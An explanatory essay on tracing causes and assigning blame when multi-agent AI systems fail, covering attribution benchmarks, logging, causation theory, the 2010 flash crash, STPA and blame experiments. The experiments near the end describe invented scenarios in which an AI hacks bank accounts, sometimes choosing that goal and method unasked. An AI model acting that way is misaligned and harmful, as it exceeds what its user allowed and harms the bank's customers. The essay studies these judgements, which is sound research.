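The activations unsurprisingly contain more information about the faulty step than the model's answer does. The model computes its answer from them, so by the data-processing inequality the answer cannot contain more than they do. The size of the gap is more striking, but the probe had the advantage of training on labelled records, while the model answered without any training on the task. The probe may have partly learned what faulty steps in this benchmark tend to look like, rather than how to work out why a particular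 task failed.

Zheng and colleagues also got some of this information into the answer, using a method they call grafting. They identified the components of each model that draw most heavily on the faulty step and those that most influence the answer, then added a signal from the first group to the second. With grafting, Qwen 7B correctly identified the faulty step in 30.2% of the short records and 10.7% of the long ones.

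Other researchers try to give the model less to work out at once. For example, the method in *DCFA* (2026) maps which steps depend on which, then examines individual chains of dependence. If large models have the same gap between activations and answers, methods like these could make long records easier to analyse without new evidence. Zheng and colleagues did not probe the large commercial models, so it is still uncertain whether those models have this gap.

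### Fuller records and repeat runs

Who&When's records contain what each agent wrote, but not everything it was given to read. If an agent reports the wrong price, its output doesn't show whether it made the mistake itself or received the wrong price from another agent. Chen and colleagues examined all 184 failures and concluded that in at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably find the cause from outputs alone.

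The researchers collected full records of 220 failures, including each agent's inputs and instructions and the design of the system. They also kept the systems working so that a model could rerun them from a chosen step. The models they used date from 2024 and 2025.

| Evidence available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full record and repeat runs | 66.7% | 33.3% |

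Full records nearly doubled the models' accuracy in finding the faulty step, so missing data had been a large part of the problem, even in a field where software can save everything. The models still missed about 70% of the faulty steps. In both results, the models were given the correct answer to the task. Without it, the accuracy of the full-record method fell to 26.1%.

Chen and colleagues define the faulty step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through, they place the faulty step at the check, because the system could have recovered until then. Who&When uses a different definition, which places the faulty step at the invention. Two investigators could therefore read the same complete record correctly and still name different steps.

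Running the system again from a suspected step can test whether that step was at fault. Ma and colleagues changed the instruction or plan at the suspected step, kept everything before it the same, and let the system continue. This turned 18% of failed attempts into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another, and it confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the suspicions. Some could not be tested because the agents did not follow the corrected instruction.

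A success after a correction may also be luck, because agents can behave differently from one run to the next, even from the same starting point. To tell whether the correction mattered, researchers would have to repeat the run many times with and without it. If the task succeeds 20% of the time without the correction and 40% with it, they would need about 80 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Repeating an agent's run this often is expensive but possible, while a harm that spread through the French labour market can't be rerun at all.

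### Several faulty steps, or none

Some of the low scores come from questions with no single right answer. Ma and colleagues rechecked 29 of the Who&When failures and considered the official label doubtful in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In five, two agents had both made mistakes. For example, one agent told another to click a button that did not exist, and the second clicked something unrelated without reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the cases with clear labels and 7% of the doubtful ones.

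In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step they considered faulty in 289 records. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. The researchers argue that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by assuming a single cause. They instead scored each model on how well its ranking of the steps matched the number of experts who had marked each one. Out of a maximum of 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on records averaging 8 steps and 0.44 on records averaging 33, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for a random ranking.

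This is a fair criticism of benchmarks that accept only one answer. But a step that only one expert marked could be a reasonable alternative or that expert's mistake, and the agreement figures do not show which. The difference between short and long records remained when several answers were allowed, though the advantage over a random ranking was again at least as large on the long ones.

Naagarajan and Streif used a stricter definition that a computer can check. They studied agents that handle requests from simulated airline and retail customers by changing entries in a database. They defined a decisive step as the first database change after which the correct actions can no longer produce the right result. In their main collection, only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a step. In most of the others, the agent stopped too early, when it could still have done what the customer wanted.

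The share of failures with a decisive step depended heavily on the agent and the task. For the same agent, 36.4% of airline failures had such a step, compared with 2.3% of retail failures. Across all the benchmarks checked, the share ranged from 0% to 87.4%. Where no decisive step existed, the point at which the agent gave up was labelled instead, usually at the end of the record. On one set of retail tasks, always naming the last step therefore matched the label 96% of the time, far more often than any method that used the record.

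A failure without a decisive step in this sense still has a cause, because the agent might have succeeded if it had carried on. But the failure did not become unavoidable at any earlier point, so an investigator who looks for such a point will find nothing or pick a step by convention.

### What better logs can fix

The Gradient Institute, which wrote *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* for the Australian government, gives three reasons why investigators may be unable to say which agent caused a harm. The record may be incomplete or scattered among the agents, the decisive step may be hard to identify even in a complete record, or causation may be diffuse, with no decisive step.

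Chen and colleagues' results strongly support the institute's view that better record-keeping is the way to fix incomplete records. The institute's case for better record-keeping is weaker when the decisive step is hard to identify, because models often miss such steps even with the full record, and experts reading the same record disagree about them. Better methods of analysis and repeat runs may help more in those cases than more logging.

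The institute recommends that organisations log each agent's actions, the messages and tasks it passes on, its intermediate outputs and the relevant context. Each running copy of an agent should have its own permanent identifier, since a log that mentions only "the search agent" is of little use if ten copies were running. The identifier should also link to a named person responsible for that agent. Otherwise an investigator may find which agent was at fault and still not know who authorised it, for instance if several people shared one account.

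These measures are easiest when one organisation runs all the agents. If agents from several companies work together, each company may hold only its own part of the record. A large record is hard to read even when one company holds nearly all of it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes one such case. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying the July 2026 security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to cover, so they left much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". Their data also missed a small fraction of the activity.

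The Gradient Institute concludes that when a harm has no decisive step, investigators can attribute it only to all the participating agents together. It advises organisations to decide in advance which people will be responsible for the system, so that accountability does not depend on finding one agent to blame afterwards.

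## When many causes combine and no single step is decisive

Some failures have no decisive step because several causes produced them together. The but-for test, which counts something as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it, cannot single out a cause of these failures. If each cause would have been enough on its own, removing any one would not have prevented the harm, so none passes the test. If the harm needed all of them, every one passes, and the test gives no reason to pick one.

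### Two fires and a polluted river

In *Anderson v. Minneapolis*, a 1920 Minnesota case, sparks from a railway engine started a fire that merged with another of unknown origin and burned the plaintiff's property. The other fire would have done all the damage alone, so the railway was not a but-for cause, but the court still held it liable. Kohn (2022), in *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes*, explains that the case has long stood for the rule that each of several sufficient causes counts as a cause. Modern courts rarely apply the rule, perhaps because forensic evidence usually shows which cause acted first. Kohn thought the pandemic might revive it. For example, if a woman catches the virus after having lunch with two infected colleagues, either of them was probably enough to infect her.

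In an example from *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015), company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. Whether each company is a but-for cause of the deaths depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill the fish.

| Amount that kills the fish | If A had dumped nothing | If B had dumped nothing | But-for cause |
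|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | Fish live | Fish live | Both companies |
| 80 kg | Fish live | Fish die | A only |
| 50 kg | Fish die | Fish die | Neither company |

The companies behave identically in all three rows. In the last row the river is the most fragile, and the test clears them both.

Many harms have far more contributors. Suppose a hospital's booking server fails whenever 800 or more AI agents query it in the same second, and one morning 1,000 do. If any one agent had not queried it, the other 999 would still have made it fail. No single agent is therefore a but-for cause of the failure, even though the agents' queries together were its only cause.

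Some philosophers reply that any contribution might be the decisive one. If a shop orders a crate of 25 chickens each time it sells 25, one purchase has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, so on average it adds one chicken to the shop's orders. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh, 2023) sets out this reasoning and its limits. One limit is that people often know they are nowhere near the threshold. If the server receives between 950 and 1,050 queries every morning, the chance that exactly 800 arrive is close to zero, so each agent's expected effect is also close to zero.

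Some harms may have no sharp threshold. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) calls the general difficulty the problem of collective impact. In a case she adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, ten thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men. Each pint gives every man one more drop, which she thinks is too little for him to feel, yet together the pints relieve their thirst. Her critics answer that ten thousand drops could not make a difference if no single drop did.

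Even a large contribution makes no difference if somebody else would have made it instead. One of Venkatesh's examples is emissions under a trading scheme with a fixed cap, where a permit that one firm does not need goes to another. Another is the clothing industry as the philosopher Iris Marion Young described it. A factory owner who improved conditions would lose orders to a harsher rival, and a multinational that paid its factories more would be at the same disadvantage. No company in the chain can change the outcome for the overworked employee by acting alone.

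### Actual causation

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw is plainly the cause, but it fails the but-for test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Lewis's method of checking each link, which worked for the two assassins, fails too. Unlike the second assassin, Billy does not hold back. His rock is still in the air, so the shattering does not depend on Suzy's rock at any point in its flight.

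The computer scientists Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed a definition of "actual causes" that handles such cases. The analyst starts with a model, which lists the relevant variables (whether Suzy throws, whether Billy's rock hits the bottle, and so on) and gives an equation for how each depends on the others. An event is then an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

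1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. With certain other variables held fixed, the outcome would not have happened without the event.
3. The cause includes nothing superfluous. Otherwise "Suzy threw a rock and sneezed" would count as a cause.

The difficulty is deciding which variables the analyst may hold fixed, and at what values. Halpern's 2015 version has the simplest rule, that variables may be held only at their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If the analyst holds that fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle stays intact, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle would break without it whichever variables the analyst holds at their actual values.

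For the merged fires, this version gives the odder answer that the two fires together are the cause and each alone is only part of it. The analyst may not assume that the second fire never burned, because it did. Earlier versions allowed that assumption, so they counted each fire as a cause, in agreement with the Minnesota court. But the same freedom produced some strange results. If candidate A beats B by 17 votes to 2 and a third candidate gets none, the earlier versions count the two votes for B among the causes of A's victory. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and he judges them by their usefulness.

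The answer also depends on the causal model. If it has no variable for whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares this to evidence in court, where the side on which a bullet entered the body may show who fired the fatal shot. Similarly, a log that records what each AI agent did, but not which action took effect first, may leave out the fact needed to distinguish the cause from its backup.

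Halpern restricts the account to models without feedback. An analyst can often represent a feedback loop in such a model by using a separate variable for each moment, so that this minute's price affects the next minute's orders, and those orders affect the price after that. This might be manageable for one person and one chatbot, but a model of a market with thousands of traders would be enormous, and most of its equations would be unknown.

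### Degrees of responsibility

An actual cause may be indispensable or one of a thousand. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure the difference with a degree of responsibility:

degree = 1 / (1 + *k*)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this cause. An event that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5. If any one of the six supporters had voted the other way, the candidate would have lost, so *k* is 0 and each supporter's degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides to make the result 6–5, at which point one more switch would reverse it. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree is 1/6.

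| Case | Other changes needed (*k*) | Degree for each cause |
|---|---|---|
| Election won 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| Merged fires | 1 | 1/2 |
| Election won 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| Server that fails at 800 queries and gets 1,000 | 200 | 1/201 |
| Election won 1,001–0 | 500 | 1/501 |

These degrees do not add up to 1, so a court could not use them directly to divide damages. They add up to 6 for the six voters in the close election and to about 1.8 for the eleven in the unanimous one. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility.

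The measure also gives every change equal weight, however far-fetched, and its result depends on which changes the model allows. In the river example, where it takes 80 kilograms of waste to kill the fish, company B has a degree of 0 if A could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing. If A might have dumped 50, B's degree rises to 1/2 even though B acted no differently, because B's waste would then have been decisive.

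Chockler and Halpern assume that the facts are known when they calculate responsibility. For cases where the facts are not known, they define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility someone should expect to have, given what they knew. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which, that one has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Neither number depends on the marksmen's intentions.

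### Causes that do not carry along a chain

Checking every link in a long causal chain does not always establish that the first event caused the last. In the purple flame example, the inference failed because the effect in one link was not quite the same as the cause in the next, but it can also fail when the two are the same.

Each link in a causal chain can meet the but-for test even when the whole chain does not. In an example by the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls down a mountain towards a hiker. He sees it, ducks and walks on unhurt. The boulder caused him to duck, since he would not have ducked without it. Ducking caused him to walk on, since otherwise the boulder would have hit him. But the boulder did not cause him to walk on, because he would have done so without it.

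The boulder creates a threat and also sets off the response that cancels it. This can happen at many points in a long chain involving people, because people respond to threats. In the nuclear sketch, suppose that better tracking leads the rival to build quieter submarines, and that these discourage an attack in the next crisis. Each step causes the next, but if the old submarines would have been safe enough without the tracking, it would be wrong to credit the tracking with the peace.

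In Lewis's theory, if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first also causes the third, so he accepted that the boulder caused the hiker to walk on. He thought this sounds wrong only because boulders generally stop hikers, and people confuse what usually happens with what happened this time. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, the boulder is not a cause. The dispute matters little to someone deciding what to prevent, because both sides agree that removing the boulder would not have changed the outcome.

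### Normal accidents

When a harm needs many conditions at once, each condition passes the but-for test, which creates the opposite problem of too many causes. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that such combinations will eventually cause a serious accident in some systems, even if no part fails badly.

Two properties, complexity and tight coupling, make a system prone to this. In a complex system, parts can interact in ways nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects others, and there is little slack in which to stop it. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, gives examples. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand a failure even if they cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.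 A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things went wrong, three of which had happened before, and operators could easily have handled any of the four separately. Together they produced correct but misleading instrument readings. The operators responded to these readings as they had been trained to, which made matters worse, and over half of the reactor core melted. All of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours later had not seen the problem afresh.

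The theory's supporters acknowledge that accidents of this kind are rare. According to the entry, the best-known disasters of the following years, including the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, were not normal accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes. Bhopal still needed a combination of circumstances to kill thousands. The US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years with the same potential, but the other conditions, such as the right wind or a nearby population, were missing.

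According to the same entry, investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident tend to blame them. Hardly anyone examines the plants that had A and B without an accident, so a third condition that made the difference may go unnoticed.

Researchers on "high reliability organisations" challenged the theory by pointing to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have few accidents even though the researchers considered them complex and tightly coupled. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that these systems are neither. Air traffic control, for example, is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes.

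Dulac and colleagues object that Perrow was too pessimistic. He considered only one way of making systems safer, adding backups, and he was right that backups add complexity. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to a Michigan reactor for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also remove hazards, simplify designs and loosen the coupling between parts. They can limit the damage without predicting the cause, as shipbuilders do by providing lifeboats.

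*Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* questions whether any evidence could count against the theory. A long record without accidents does not rule out a future one, and an analyst can often choose a system's boundary so that an accident does or does not count as a normal accident. This is a serious problem if the theory is a prediction. Predicting that an accident will eventually happen is of little use without a rate, because a plant that would have one such accident in ten thousand years may close after fifty.

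Perrow's two properties are more useful for predicting which accidents will be hard to understand. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, expect AI components to make systems harder for operators to comprehend. They describe an older example in automatic controllers that adjust themselves as they run. When conditions stay steady for a long time, such a controller gets too little information to keep its settings from drifting. It suddenly begins to swing back and forth. The swings supply the missing information and it settles down again, so an engineer who inspected it afterwards would find nothing broken.

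### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, with investors already nervous about Greek government debt, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or 9%, below the previous day's close. Some shares briefly traded for a cent and others for $100,000.

The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their staff's explanation nearly five months later. According to it, a mutual fund company started an automated sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale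 of the same size by the same company, using methods that took price and time into account, had taken more than five hours.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They rarely hold contracts for long, so they soon began to sell, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. These trades raised the trading volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. In four and a half minutes the price fell by more than 5%.

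At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The price steadied, then began to rise. Meanwhile, many firms' programs had stopped trading individual shares because the price movements looked like errors. With few buyers left, the only offers available for some orders were token ones that nobody had expected to use. By about 3 p.m., most shares were back near their earlier prices.

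In this account one order set off a feedback loop, but the regulators' critics doubted that the order was responsible. The exchange's owner, CME Group, replied that the order made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% while it was running, and that more than half of its contracts were sold as the price was rising. Nanex, a market data company that examined the fund's trades, argued that the fund's program had mostly waited for buyers instead of pushing the price down. These objections weaken the idea that a single huge sale crushed the market, but the order could still have mattered, since a modest sale can have a large effect when few people want to buy.

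High-frequency traders were also suspected. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) used records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade, and found that these traders had not changed their trading pattern when prices fell. If so, they helped spread the crash by trading as they normally did. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) looked at the links between markets. Some traders normally keep the price of the E-mini in line with that of a fund that tracks the same index, and this activity seems to have broken down shortly before the worst of the fall.

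Researchers disagreed about whether there had been a warning sign before the crash. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) devised a measure of how one-sided trading had become and reported that it was unusually high beforehand. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) calculated the same measure differently and found that it peaked afterwards.

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. US prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. They said that on the day of the crash his program kept up to about $200 million of sell orders in the E-mini market for more than two hours, at times over a quarter of all sell orders there. The program changed or replaced the orders more than 19,000 times and cancelled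 them at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest fall. The regulators' 2010 report had not mentioned spoofing.

A CFTC official said that Sarao was at least significantly responsible for the imbalance between buyers and sellers, one of the conditions that led to the crash. That is a weaker claim than saying he caused the crash. He had also used the program on many days when no crash followed, a comparison that investigators tend to neglect. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) concluded from detailed order data that market conditions and the fund's order would have been enough to cause the crash without him, and that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused it. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, and nobody had to prove in court that he caused the crash. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year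 of home confinement.

If the crash needed the nervous market, the fund's order and Sarao's orders, each was a but-for cause. If the market was so fragile that either the fund's order or Sarao's orders would have been enough, neither set was a but-for cause. To find out which is true, an investigator would have to rerun the afternoon without one set of orders. The exchange had recorded what every trader did, but not what thousands of traders and programs would have done if prices had moved differently. Researchers can run this kind of test more easily on AI agents that they can restart from a saved point.

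The episode lasted minutes and left excellent records, so neither delay nor missing data explains why people still dispute its cause. The chain was very long, measured by the thousands of later decisions that could have changed the outcome, and this may be part of the explanation. But an equally long series of trades that did not respond to one another would have been much easier to analyse.

### Controlling a system without finding a broken part

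Regulators acted before there was an agreed cause. In June 2010, more than three months before their report, they introduced five-minute trading pauses for individual shares whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. A pause gives people time to step in, whatever caused the fall.

The engineer Nancy Leveson, one of the critics of Perrow mentioned above, made this approach systematic. In 2004 she published STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. In this model, an accident happens when the people, software and rules that control a system fail to keep it within safe limits. This can happen because a part breaks, or because one part acts on outdated information even though every part does what its designers specified.

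STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method for applying this model before an accident. Leveson and Thomas set out its four steps in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). An invented example shows how they work. A hospital uses an AI system to control a patient's insulin pump. Insulin lowers blood sugar, and nurses can also inject it by hand.

The analysts begin with the loss they want to prevent, which is serious injury to the patient. One hazard that could lead to it is too much insulin in the body, so the safety constraint is that the total insulin from the pump and the nurses must stay below a safe limit.

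They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what information comes back. The AI sends commands to the pump. A sensor reports the patient's blood sugar to the AI every few minutes. Nurses can inject insulin or stop the pump, and the AI receives the record of an injection when a nurse enters it in the patient's chart.

In the third step, the analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. STPA provides four possibilities, which they apply here to the AI's command to give insulin.

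| Way a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The AI orders no insulin when blood sugar is dangerously high |
| The controller gives it | The AI orders insulin when the patient already has enough in the body |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The AI orders a mealtime dose long before the meal arrives |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The AI keeps the pump running after blood sugar has fallen |

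Finally, they look for scenarios that could lead to each unsafe command. Suppose a nurse injects insulin at noon and, as hospital rules allow, enters it in the chart at the end of her round at 12:30. Insulin takes time to work, so at 12:10 the sensor still correctly reports high blood sugar. The chart doesn't yet show the injection, so the AI calculates the right dose for a patient who has had no insulin, and the pump delivers a second dose. The sensor, the AI, the pump and the nurse have all done what they were supposed to do.

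An engineer who listed the ways each part could break might never find this scenario, because no part breaks in it. The remedy is to change the information the AI receives, for example by having nurses scan each syringe before use and blocking the pump until the AI has recorded the injection. Leveson and Thomas report comparisons in which STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many others, often involving software. They developed and teach the method, so comparisons by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

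STPA does not estimate probabilities. It shows that a double dose is possible but not how often to expect one, so a hospital that could afford only some of the remedies would need other evidence to choose between them. Leveson regards the lack of probabilities as a strength, because failure rates for software and human decisions are often little better than guesses. The method can also miss causes. If the analysts forget that a doctor on another ward can order insulin, they may not discover the omission in later steps.

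The method also does not identify who was at fault. After a double dose, the analysts would explain why the nurse's delay made sense under the rules and why the AI had no record of the injection. That may be the most useful explanation for the hospital, but the patient's family still would not know whom to sue.

Someone must also have the power to impose the constraints. The hospital can change its own charts and pumps, and an exchange can stop trading. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that when AI agents belong to different organisations, failures can arise from interactions that no single organisation can control. Analysts can still use STPA to describe the missing control, but the organisations would have to agree on who should provide it.

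## How people assign blame along a chain

The family of a patient who receives a double dose of insulin will want to know what caused it, whether anyone deserves blame, and who has to explain what happened and pay for it. In a short chain, one person is often the answer to all these questions. A driver who runs a red light while texting and hits a cyclist caused the injury, is to blame for it and ought to pay.

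When a causal chain has more than one link, the party closest to the harm, the party to blame and the party that has to pay can all be different. Suppose a garage skips a check on a van's brakes, the brakes fail, and the van hits a parked car. The driver was at the wheel, but the garage is to blame, and the firm that owns the van may have to pay. People can also cause harm without deserving blame. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) give the example of a marksman whose shot people may consider reasonable if the person he hit would otherwise have endangered his colleagues.

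In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish four kinds of responsibility: being a cause, having the duties of a role, being legally liable and being morally responsible. They argue that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks. It cannot be liable, they argue, because no legal system treats it as a person, or morally responsible, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. If they are right, whoever is to blame or must pay for a harm an AI system causes is someone other than the system, however short the chain.

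### Near, deliberate and foreseeable causes

In experiments reported in *Judgments of cause and blame* (Lagnado and Channon, 2008), participants gave later events in a causal chain higher ratings for cause and blame than earlier ones. They also gave higher ratings to deliberate acts than to unintended acts or physical events, and to acts whose results were easier to foresee.

The preference for near causes is weaker when a person started the chain. In *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010) found that people tend to choose the most recent cause in a series of physical events, but look further back if a human action lies behind that cause. In *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains*, McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007) suggest a reason. Their participants preferred deliberate acts as explanations largely because society seemed able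 to control such acts, not because the acts made the outcome more likely. This resembles Rasmussen's point that investigators stop when they find something they know how to fix.

Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014), in *The good, the bad, and the timely*, removed most of these differences by having two people do the same thing. Alice and Zoe each log in to their company's central computer, and nobody knows that having two people logged in at once will trigger an effect. Participants tended to say that whoever logged in later had caused it. This preference almost disappeared if only the earlier person had broken a rule, even though the rule was unrelated to the effect.

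Judgements of blame can influence judgements of cause. Alicke (1992), in *Culpable Causation*, told participants about a speeding driver who had an accident. They named him as its main cause more often if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than to hide an anniversary present. When witnesses tell an investigator what caused an accident, their answers may therefore partly reflect whom they blame. The influence may also run the other way. In Mandel (2010), *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm*, participants' ratings of causal impact predicted how much they blamed someone, but their ratings of control and foreseeability did not.

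### Whether distance alone lowers blame

Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, tested the effect of a longer causal chain by adding a step to a story. In one story, Adam instructs Ben to attack Veronica. Depending on the version, she either dies of her injuries or survives with a permanently damaged leg, which later makes her fall down a flight of stairs and die. Across three such stories and 256 participants, the extra step slightly lowered ratings of how much both men had caused the harm and how much punishment they deserved, but had no significant effect on blame.

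The researchers then ran a larger experiment, with 384 participants, in which the stories made clear whether each man intended the final harm. This time the extra step had no significant effect on ratings of cause, blame or punishment. It only made the harm seem less foreseeable. The article's abstract lists blame among the judgements that fell with distance, but neither experiment supports that.

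Other researchers have found that distance affects moral judgement. *A Causal Proximity Effect in Moral Judgment* reports three experiments with 1,302 participants, who judged more leniently when chains were longer or their links weaker. The effect was small after the researchers controlled for factors that earlier studies had not separated from distance. Engelmann (2022), in *The role of causal representations in moral judgment*, explains the effect by foreseeability. A chain can seem a weaker connection than a direct cause, so people assume that whoever started it was less able to foresee the harm.

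Distance alone therefore seems to lower blame very little, if at all. But this evidence comes from fairly short chains. Cheung and colleagues added a single step, and participants blamed both men so heavily in every version that a small difference would have been hard to detect. In a chain that runs for years through several governments, the harm might be almost impossible to foresee, which could lower blame much more.

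Intention affected blame more than distance along the chain did. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* (Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, 2024) reports average blame ratings out of 100 from another experiment with the same story. When Adam asked Ben only to "rough up" the victim, participants gave Adam 85 and Ben 94. When Adam asked Ben to kill the victim, both got 92.

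Participants' ratings of cause in the 2026 study did not follow the but-for test. They generally rated the attacker as more of a cause than the man who gave the order. Yet they thought the harm less likely to have happened without the man who gave the order (15%) than without the attacker (23%), and put the chance that he would have found another attacker at 69%.

### When one link is an AI system

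Researchers have also studied chains that include an AI system, in five online experiments with British and American participants. In the main story, an AI hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank after a conversation with a user called Henry Brown. Participants rated Brown and the AI from 0 to 100 on how much each had caused the losses, deserved blame and could have foreseen the outcome.

In one experiment, 162 people each read one of three versions of a story. In the first, Brown tells the AI to get money by breaking into the bank's accounts. In the second, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and it decides to hack the bank. In the third, he mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the AI chooses both the goal and the method.

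| What the AI decided | User: cause | User: blame | User: foreseeability | AI: cause | AI: blame | AI: foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither goal nor method | 82 | 87 | 82 | 62 | 47 | 52 |
| Method only | 51 | 50 | 42 | 80 | 74 | 69 |
| Goal and method | 48 | 49 | 41 | 78 | 73 | 69 |

The AI carries out the hack in all three versions, so its position in the chain cannot explain the difference. Participants mainly blamed whoever decided to hack the bank, but they still gave Brown a blame score of 49 when he had only talked about his plans.

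The researchers then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and Brown did the hacking. When the AI told him to hack the bank, Brown's blame score was 87 and the AI's was 57. Brown had also scored 87 when he gave the AI that order. When the AI asked only for money and Brown chose to hack the bank, he scored 94, while the AI had scored 74 for the same choice. People seem to hold a human more responsible than a machine in the same position.

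Another experiment, with 159 participants, added the company that developed the AI. In the scenario where Brown orders the hack, the developer already knows from its tests that the AI can suggest ways to attack banks, but releases it to get ahead of competitors. In the scenario where the AI chooses to hack, the developer has not tested it properly, and Brown has gone shopping and left it unsupervised.

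| Version | Rating | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | Cause | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| | Blame | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| | Foreseeability | 71 | 53 | 81 |
| AI chooses to hack | Cause | 38 | 73 | 82 |
| | Blame | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| | Foreseeability | 25 | 61 | 62 |

In both versions, participants blamed the developer more than the AI, even though the developer acted long before the hack and did not intend it. This gives no support to the idea that people overlook whoever acted first. But participants were reacting to a short invented story, and a jury that hears weeks of evidence might judge differently.

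### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, which is that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in 1996, because many people and companies usually contribute to a piece of software. Porter and colleagues consider AI an especially severe case of the problem.

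People may assign more blame in total when there are more candidates for it. In the last of the five experiments, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the AI chose to hack, Brown's blame rating was 28, compared with 50 when the AI was described as a single system. The two components got 70 and 79, so the total rose from roughly 120 to 180. *Causes, Enablers and the Law* also reports that people assign more total blame when more actors are involved.

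Brown made the same request in both cases, and splitting the AI into components did not meaningfully lengthen the chain. If the description alone caused the drop, a company could make a user look less guilty, or itself look less central, just by listing more parts. The comparison is imperfect because different people read the two stories and only the earlier one mentioned Brown's political campaign.

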